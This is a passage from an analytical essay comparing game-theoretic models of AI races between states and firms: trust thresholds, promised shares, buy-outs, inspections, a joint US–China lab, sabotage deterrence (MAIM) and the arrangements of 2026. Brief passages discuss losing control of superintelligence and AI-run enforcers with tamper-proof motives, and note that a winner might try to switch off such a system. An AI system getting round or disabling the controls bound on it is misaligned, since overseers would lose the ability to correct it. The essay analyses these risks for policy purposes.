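
- If C is below 1.59, both states race.
- If C is between 1.59 and 8.86, they face a trust dilemma.
- If C is above 8.86, each pauses even if the other races.

The trust needed in the middle range falls quickly as C rises, from 79% at a C of 2 to 48% at a C of 3. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the two boundaries to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then raises the chance of winning only to 68%. A state gains less from racing when it is unsure whether superintelligence is close.

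The results differ when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader then pauses even against a racing rival once C is above 0.97, while the laggard races against a pausing leader until C reaches 3.66. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

The leader in this model can pause because it will probably win anyway, but a laggard that pauses gives up its best chance of winning and gets nothing in return. With a promised share, the laggard is usually the one that should hold back, because the share gives it a reason to stop if it believes the promise.

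Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Most of this is evidence of what scientists and voters think, but the model depends on what national leaders think and what each leader believes about the other.

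### When each side expects the other to go ahead

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Two players who are indifferent to risk are deciding when to deploy AGI. Let V be its value, I the cost of deploying it and π the chance that it is safe. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The follower, meaning the player that did not deploy first, receives a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

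Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Suppose that AGI is worth 100, is 80% likely to be safe and costs 10 to deploy, that each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster, and that the follower gets nothing. Deploying first has an expected value of −130, and letting the rival deploy first has an expected value of −200. Each player therefore rushes to deploy, even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither did.

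In this example a player deploys at a loss whenever AGI is worth between 12.5 and 262.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If the disaster were twice as damaging, the upper end would rise to 512.5 and the lower end would stay the same. A worse disaster lowers the expected payoff from deploying but gives neither player more reason to wait.

But the disaster cancels out only because one player always deploys. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race has begun, which amounts to setting q at zero. If both players might wait, a third outcome is possible, in which nobody risks the disaster. Suppose this outcome is worth 0 to each player. In the example, a player should then wait if it thinks its rival is more than 35% likely to wait too.

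The case for restraint is weaker if a disaster would also strike those who hold back, even when both sides can choose restraint. In the 10,000-unit game, suppose any race carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that leaves its victims with a thousandth of a unit. For holding back to be the better choice, a party with logarithmic utility must be 63% sure that its rival will hold back if the catastrophe spares those who do, and 69% sure if it strikes everyone.

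Tan contrasts this pessimistic result with a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The 10,000-unit game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma on the same condition, when d exceeds the 0.30 gained by racing alone. Tan's explanation is that the RAND model describes the decision to start a race, while the newer one describes the decision to deploy once a race is under way. The two models therefore differ less in their payoffs than in whether the parties can still stop.

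A promised share could help even at that late stage. If the follower receives half the value, neither player gains by deploying first. In the example, the suicide region closes once the follower's share reaches 48.8%. But if the winner honours an equal split only 90% of the time, the promise is worth 45% of the value to a player indifferent to risk, so the region stays open. If the promise is equally reliable whoever wins, an equal split must be at least 97.6% reliable to close the region. In this model, the required reliability rises with the loss from a disaster, reaching 99.75% for ten times as large a loss.

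Sharing doesn't help if a player distrusts its rival's competence. A player that thinks its own system is more likely to be safe has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the chances of a safe outcome that the player assigns to the two systems. In the example, one extra percentage point of confidence is worth 10, the whole cost of deployment. The player would then deploy an AGI worth nothing, just to keep its rival from deploying first.

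### Restraint that either side can reverse

Some pauses do not leave a party dependent on its rival's goodwill. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would do this voluntarily.

In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm can see the other's progress and can pause or restart at any time. A firm that falls behind still earns money, but less. The firms make no promises to each other, and each is restrained by how the other might respond.

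Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let v be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and h the risk of disaster per unit of time in a race. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- If h is below (1 − v)(a − b), the firms race, and keeping pace with safety research is not stable.
- If h is between (1 − v)(a − b) and (1 − v)a, racing and keeping pace are both stable.
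- If h is above (1 − v)a, keeping pace is stable and a permanent race is not.

With a = 2, b = 1 and v = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle case is another trust dilemma. Both firms prefer to keep pace with safety research, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only loses its lead. Each may race because it expects the other to. They can sustain restraint if each threatens to race forever after any breach.

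That threat works only if the firms discover a breach quickly. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay, during which a firm that cheats can build a lead. Suppose h is constant, the boundaries are as above and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. When h is 0.75, restraint fails if the delay is longer than about 0.27 units of time. When h is 0.9, restraint can hold with a delay of up to about 0.61, and when h is 1 or more, it can hold with a delay of any length.

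In other models, more openness is not always safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that revealing each side's capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but makes them cut back drastically on safety to win if they learn they are close. Openness is safer overall in their model unless even a small lead is likely to decide the race. Similarly, Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm both sides while AGI is far off, but to set off a sprint once the laggard can see that its rival is about to finish.

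Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though they wrote the model for firms. The model fits states less well the more decisive a lead is. A firm that discovers it has been cheated can start racing again and recover some of its profits, but a state whose rival has already gained a decisive strategic advantage can't respond that way, so its threat to race would not deter the rival.

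### When a leader can pay a laggard to stop

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft they label preliminary, study a buy-out. In their model, a leader and a laggard make discoveries at random until one of them reaches "transformative" AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every period and the loser pays a fixed cost, which is the same whether the loser raced or agreed to hold back.

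The simplest deal is for the leader to pay the laggard, period by period, not to do research. It can fail for the following reasons:

1. The leader keeps making discoveries and the laggard doesn't, so the gap between them grows.
2. A larger gap makes a renewed race less dangerous to the leader, so the leader is willing to pay less.
3. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it would not race even without payment, and the leader can safely stop paying.
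4. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing just before that point.
5. The leader foresees that too and stops paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the deal collapses before it begins.

Paying everything in advance fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can work if discoveries are rare enough. The point at which the leader would stop paying is then so far off that the laggard does better to keep accepting the money. This is a version of the commitment problem in which power shifts because one side keeps the agreement.

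Stafford and Trager find that a leader can sometimes do better by sharing technology. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same and the laggard can still threaten to rejoin the race. According to the abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, sharing can work where a promise of payment would not be credible, but if coming first is very valuable, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. In one of their examples, the benefit of winning is 1 per period and the harm from losing is 4. The deal then works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing.

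The deal lasts until the leader reaches transformative AI, and the leader doesn't share that last discovery. The laggard receives its reward in instalments, while it can still retaliate, and the leader owes it nothing after winning. The model therefore shows how a promise can hold during a race, but it gives no reason to believe a promise to divide the prize afterwards.

### What follows if the loser keeps more

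Several of these results depend on how badly off the loser is. The table shows what happens when the loser's position improves.

| Model | Loser's improved position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-unit game, d = 0.5 | A betrayed party keeps 10 units instead of 1 | Trust needed falls from 0.88 to 0.72 |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal states | The loser gets 0.3 instead of 0 | Joint pause becomes stable at a C of 0.81 instead of 1.59 |
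| Tan, example above | The follower gets 25% instead of nothing | Each player still deploys at a loss |
| Fudenberg and Koh, a = 2 and v = 0.5 | A rival's progress costs half as much (b = 0.5) | Restraint needs an h of at least 0.75 instead of 0.5 |
| Stafford and Trager, example above | Losing costs 1 per period instead of 4 | Sharing technology fails at every gap |

The 10,000-unit game is the clearest case of fear caused by a very low floor. At a d of 1, a party that would keep 10 units if betrayed would hold back even if it did not trust its rival. But a higher floor does not reduce greed, because when d is below 0.30 a party still gains by racing against a rival that holds back.

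Katzke and Futerman also give an example that depends on a low floor. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider subordination to China as bad as extinction, they will build it, because 20% is more than 10%. Now suppose they value victory no more than the present situation, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. They should then hold back if they consider subordination less than about 44% as bad as extinction.

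Tan's result depends less on how the follower fares. Giving the follower a quarter of the value raises its payoff in the example from −200 to −180, but deploying first is still better, at −150. Almost any unequal division leaves players some reason to deploy first if the disaster will strike them either way.

In the last two models, improving the loser's position makes restraint harder. If a rival's progress does a firm little harm, firms earn more when they all race, so the threat of a race deters cheating less. If losing would do the leader little harm, it has less reason to share technology to keep the laggard out of the race. The prospect of a terrible defeat can therefore support an agreement while the parties can still punish each other. But once a single breach is enough to win the race, the betrayed party can no longer retaliate, and a worse defeat only gives each side more reason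 to race first.

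## Arrangements that protect the party that holds back

A party that cannot punish its rival after the rival has won must arrange its protection beforehand. It can try to make the winner more likely to deliver the promised share, which raises q. It can also lower the break-even q, either by securing something it would keep if the winner cheated or by staying able to race again. The table shows how much these last two protections are worth in the 10,000-unit example, with an even chance of winning a race. Except where noted, a party that holds back and is cheated keeps 1 unit.

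| Racer's floor (units) | Abstainer's protection | Break-even q, logarithmic utility | Break-even q, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.541 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 20% chance of winning after a betrayal | 0.414 | 0.375 |
| 1 | Floor of 10 units | 0.371 | 0 |
| 10 | None | 0.676 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 20% chance of winning after a betrayal | 0.586 | 0.938 |
| 10 | Floor of 10 units | 0.556 | 0.5005 |
| 10 | Both | 0.429 | 0.375 |

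If a defeated racer would keep 10 units, a guaranteed 10 units and a one-in-five chance of winning are worth about the same to a party with logarithmic utility. For a more cautious party, with g = 2, the guarantee cuts the trust it needs from 95% to about 50%. The chance of winning cuts it only to 94%, because the party would still end up with 1 unit four times out of five. The most cautious parties therefore gain most from a higher floor.

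### Inspections

When rivals agree to hold back, the main danger is that one of them secretly races ahead, and inspections are the usual remedy. Forethought cites the SALT and START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow checked each other's nuclear forces with satellites and on-site visits. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that governments could track where advanced chips are and use AI systems to help inspect data centres.

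Holding back can make sense even if inspectors miss some attempts to break out. Suppose a party thinks there is an even chance that its rival will try to break out, that an attempt does no harm if inspectors catch it in time, and that the rival will otherwise divide the gains as agreed. With floors of 10 for the racer and 1 for the abstainer, a party with logarithmic utility should hold back if inspectors would catch at least 35% of attempts. At g = 2, they would have to catch 90%.

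Researchers disagree about how visible a forbidden programme would be. Katzke and Futerman expect a project to build superintelligence to be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy, and they argue that inspections have worked under those conditions. But Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, expect the models with the greatest military value to be the same ones that cure diseases and create wealth. If they are right, a government could claim a civilian purpose for almost any data centre, and inspectors would have to find out what the computers were doing. That could expose secrets, although Forethought hopes AI will make it possible to check compliance without revealing anything compromising.

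Inspections help much less in a buy-out. The leader is building openly, so the abstainer has no secret development to detect, and inspectors cannot tell it what the leader will do after winning.

### Binding the winner in advance

Forethought suggests that each side could hand some authority to AI systems that would punish a breach even if its leaders no longer saw any point. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system, designed to launch a nuclear counterattack even if the country's leaders were dead, was a crude version. An AI system could answer a small breach with a small punishment. A party could also set up such a system to punish itself, so that it would lose more than it gained by breaking the deal.

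A winner with logarithmic utility will cheat only if it is at least 92.5% sure of success, so a self-punishing system with an 8% chance of reducing it to 1 unit would be enough to deter it.

In a milder version, described by Oscar Delaney in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the United States could write into the rules that govern its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block any attempt to build a new model without the same rule. Delaney thinks Washington may be reluctant to restrict itself that much.

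As Forethought acknowledges, the other side would still face the problem of inspecting the system to confirm that it did what its owner claimed. A winner with superintelligence would also have a strong reason to look for a way to switch the system off. A system that punished too readily could ruin a party that had kept its word.

The two powers could instead build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military, strong enough to deter either side and run by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal. In the past, any world police force strong enough to matter would also have been worth capturing. Forethought thinks AI might remove this obstacle, because the powers could design the enforcer's motives together and make them tamper-proof and easy to check. Before either power pulled ahead, they would need a reliable way of giving AI systems the motives their designers intend.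 Forethought accepts that any such mechanism would be largely untested early in an intelligence explosion, but is "more hopeful than not" that some combination could hold a deal together.

Forethought also suggests gradual merging, modelled on the European Union. Its members pooled trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, a currency, partly to make conflict between them less thinkable. That took decades, whereas the United States and China might have only a few years and would start with much less trust.

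### A laboratory that both countries own

Goldstein and Salib want both countries to receive advanced AI at the same time, so that neither has to rely on a promise about the future. A model is software, so one country can give another a copy at almost no cost and keep using the original. If the leader shared every new model, the laggard would catch up at once and neither would gain a decisive advantage. But a promise to share models isn't credible, because either country could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one.

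They therefore propose merging two of the strongest American and Chinese laboratories, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged laboratory more money, chips and talent than any competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with the same model but 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

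Such a laboratory would deliver the share as it produced it. If one country walked out, the other would still have the latest joint model, and half of the computers if those were on its own territory. It might then be only slightly behind. Suppose it then had a 40% chance of winning, and losing any race would leave it with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, it would need to be only 19% sure that its partner would stay.

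The plan works only while the joint laboratory remains the best in the world. A country that secretly ran a better one would have the joint models as well as its own, and its researchers could bring home everything they learned at the joint laboratory. Goldstein and Salib count the exchange of ideas as an advantage because it helps both countries, but it would also help a country that cheated. The stronger country also has less reason to join, since it would give up its lead in computing power and its chance of coming first.

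A joint laboratory also differs from the bargain Katzke and Futerman recommend, in which neither side builds superintelligence. Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because a country that gives up advanced AI also loses its civilian benefits, whereas one that builds fewer nuclear missiles can spend the savings on housing or schools. They argue that a joint laboratory could develop AI more carefully, since neither country would fear falling behind by being cautious.

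### What a betrayed party could keep

The simplest way to improve the abstainer's worst case is for the leader to hand over part of the share early. In the example, raising the worst case from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 units, less than 0.2% of the promised 5,000. But the leader has only 10 units today, so it would be giving up nearly everything. It could more easily hand over the 9 units from its first gains from AI, if the abstainer could still enforce the transfer by then.

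An advance on the promised share has the same effect as the refunded premium in the insurance models, provided that the winner can't take it back. A country with a decisive advantage could seize money or goods. Chips in the abstainer's own country, copies of models and trained specialists would protect it better because they would help it resist, which is also why a leader would be least willing to give them.

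A country with nuclear weapons already has something to protect it. Tan uses a formula to compare a nuclear standoff with an AGI race. A first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize exceeds

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's whole arsenal. With a cost of 10 and damage of 1,000, a 90% chance of destroying the arsenal puts the threshold at about 122. A 10% chance puts it at 9,100. The victim doesn't need to strike first, because its ability to strike back protects it. Tan sees no equivalent in a race to AGI, where the winner would dominate the loser in every field.

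Delaney is less sure. Like Fearon, he doubts that an attacker could disable every missile, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive. He also distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an overwhelming one, which lets its holder achieve its aims while suffering negligible harm. A country whose surviving missiles could destroy a few cities might still deter an attack, even if it would lose the war.

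A deterrent doesn't necessarily make restraint more attractive, though, because it protects a country that races and loses as well as one that abstains. If it keeps both at 1,000 units, the break-even q with logarithmic utility rises from 0.541 to 0.715, because a country with less to fear from defeat is more willing to race. The deterrent favours holding back mainly when a country that abstains would otherwise be more exposed than one that races and loses.

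Michael Mazarr's essay for a RAND project, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes broader protection. Each country would promise not to attack the other's AI programme. Each would also disperse and harden its own AI infrastructure, strengthen its cybersecurity, prepare society to keep working through disruption, and preserve a guaranteed ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it.

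Neither plan is designed for a country that has stopped building AI. Mazarr also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. He is optimistic partly because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps. If a small lead instead grew by itself into a decisive one, resilience might only delay defeat.

### Defence strong enough to make a lead harmless

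In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler hopes that AI can make each country secure whatever its rival has. AI would design and produce defensive weapons on a huge scale, along with ways of verifying that they could not be used to attack. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that countries frighten each other least when defence is stronger than attack and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

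Drexler gives each side a payoff of 95 if both seek this kind of stability. If only one does, the side that seeks domination gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, the result is uncertain but falls between those extremes. He thinks governments seek domination because they assume that stable defence is technically impossible and no state willingly accepts subordination.

These payoffs don't quite support Drexler's claim that informed and rational governments would choose cooperation, since a government that was sure of its rival's cooperation could get 100 instead of 95 by seeking domination. Cooperation is better only if the attempt might fail. If failure has a payoff of −100, a failure rate above 2.5% is enough, and strong defences could plausibly ensure that. Drexler admits that the gap of 5 may underestimate how much some people would enjoy crushing an adversary.

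He thinks a government that recognises this possibility before its rival does should press the rival towards it. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to inflict a punishment that may also harm the side making the threat, so the other side may not believe it. A warning describes what will happen anyway. A government could warn, without promising to do anything harmful itself, that an unrestrained arms race risks destroying both countries.

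Drexler's plan would keep competition but direct it towards defence, giving military contractors and intelligence agencies more work. It would therefore win domestic support more easily than disarmament. It is less useful to a country that has stopped developing AI, which could not build the new defences alone and would have to get them from the rival it feared. The plan also relies on what Drexler calls a truism, that advanced AI "properly positioned, can thwart anything", but a betrayed country's defences might not be in position when it needed them.

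### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A party that can't protect itself from a winner could try to stop its rival from winning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to try.

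This form of deterrence could suit an abstainer, because a country doesn't need to lead in AI to have spies and hackers. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, since it can't compete in AI in any other way. But sabotage doesn't give the abstainer a share. If it works, it preserves something like today's balance, which is worth 10 units in the example.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as leader and China as saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

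A threat of sabotage that may fail makes the worst case less likely but no less bad. Suppose, as a rough guess, that sabotage would save a betrayed abstainer 25% of the time, leaving it with 10 units instead of 1. If a defeated racer would keep 10 units anyway, the break-even q falls from 0.676 to 0.652 with logarithmic utility and from 0.950 to 0.936 at g = 2. Sabotage would have to succeed about 83% of the time for the more cautious party (g = 2) to accept a promise that was 80% reliable.

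The party must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose sabotage has a 25% chance of restoring 10 units but might start a war that leaves the party with a tenth of a unit. A betrayed party with logarithmic utility should go ahead if the risk of war is below 25%. For a more cautious party, with g = 2, the risk must be below 2.5%. Extreme caution makes a party value protection more but makes it less likely to carry out a threat like this.

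Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about its rival's progress to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could also prevent it. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, so a misreading could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes the assumption that outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it in time. Peter Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

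Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this danger comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also say critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage happens before a rival wins and can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They argue that a state needn't announce an exact red line either, since nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They do say that disruption would be justified if a large fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. They expect getting from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act, though one critic they answer thinks it could take days or weeks.

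The dispute matters to an abstainer because the two sides give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants countries to hide, disperse and harden them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should favour remote, exposed sites with cybersecurity below the highest level. An abstainer that relies on sabotage needs the leader's data centres to stay vulnerable. It could make that a condition of holding back, but this would also expose the leader to attack by every other country and by criminals.

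Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage mainly as a way to get governments to negotiate. They argue that states would accept inspections if the alternative were a constant risk of attack, and that inspections could gradually replace espionage and sabotage. Drexler also wants pressure to lead to verified security, but he would have it come more from the dangers of the race itself than from an attack.

### Keeping the ability to race again

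A party that can resume the race quickly gives up little by pausing. If it could resume at once with its original 50% chance of winning, it would not need to trust its rival. Suppose instead that its chance fell by 10 percentage points for each year it paused, and that losing always left it with 1 unit. With logarithmic utility, a one-year pause would require it to be 19% sure that its rival would keep the promise, a three-year pause 41% and a five-year pause 54%.

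A country that holds back could preserve more of its ability to race by keeping its researchers employed on safety work or smaller models and its data centres running for civilian purposes. That would probably improve its worst case too, since the same people and machines could help defend it. But the rival couldn't easily tell whether the country was preserving its ability to race or preparing to cheat. If the country cut this work back enough to reassure the rival, what remained might be too weak to protect it.

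Short agreements limit how much a party can lose before it reconsiders. Forethought suggests a first deal covering only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to renegotiate near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. *How to make the future better*, a forum post, recommends that any new institution governing superintelligence should lapse unless its members reauthorise it, and cites the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began under "interim agreements". An expiry date helps the party that holds back only if that party can still race when the agreement expires. Otherwise the leader can offer it less at each renewal.

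The two sides could also keep building AI in proportion to each other, with neither far enough ahead to win by a sudden breach. Forethought lists the conditions for this balanced growth:

- Each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough.
- No single breach can be decisive.
- Both care enough about future cooperation to give up a quick gain.

The second condition depends on the balance between attack and defence. Drexler would make both sides safe from attack, whereas Forethought suggests that the United States and China might each leave the other a way to disable its AI, so that a country would need a much larger lead before it could gain from betrayal. Forethought's precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles so that both superpowers would remain vulnerable. Either arrangement could protect the party that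 holds back, but a half-built defence might be worse than none, because a country that completed its defences first could attack without fearing retaliation.

### The arrangements of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. On 10 November, before a meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

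As Bessent described it, the dialogue offers no share of AI's gains and doesn't require either country to slow down. It would not protect a country that did slow down. The incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which would make the race less dangerous but wouldn't make holding back safer. Shared testing methods might eventually help inspectors. Bessent stressed that the two countries would continue to compete, and President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

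Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord that month. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Audits could make a company's promise to slow down easier to believe, but only if its competitors could see the results. The accord does not provide for sharing gains with a company that falls behind, and China is not a party to it.

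The AI companies' own proposals come closest to restraint that a party can reverse. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Amodei had called for pacing development in three steps: placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, similarly urged the United States and China to create time for research on controlling AI to catch up.

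A company that slowed down under such a plan would keep its models, staff and customers, so it could speed up again if a competitor cheated. That protection would weaken the longer the slowdown lasted, and it would fail if a competitor's lead became decisive before the evaluators reported it. Neither company's commitment offers a competitor anything for slowing down first.
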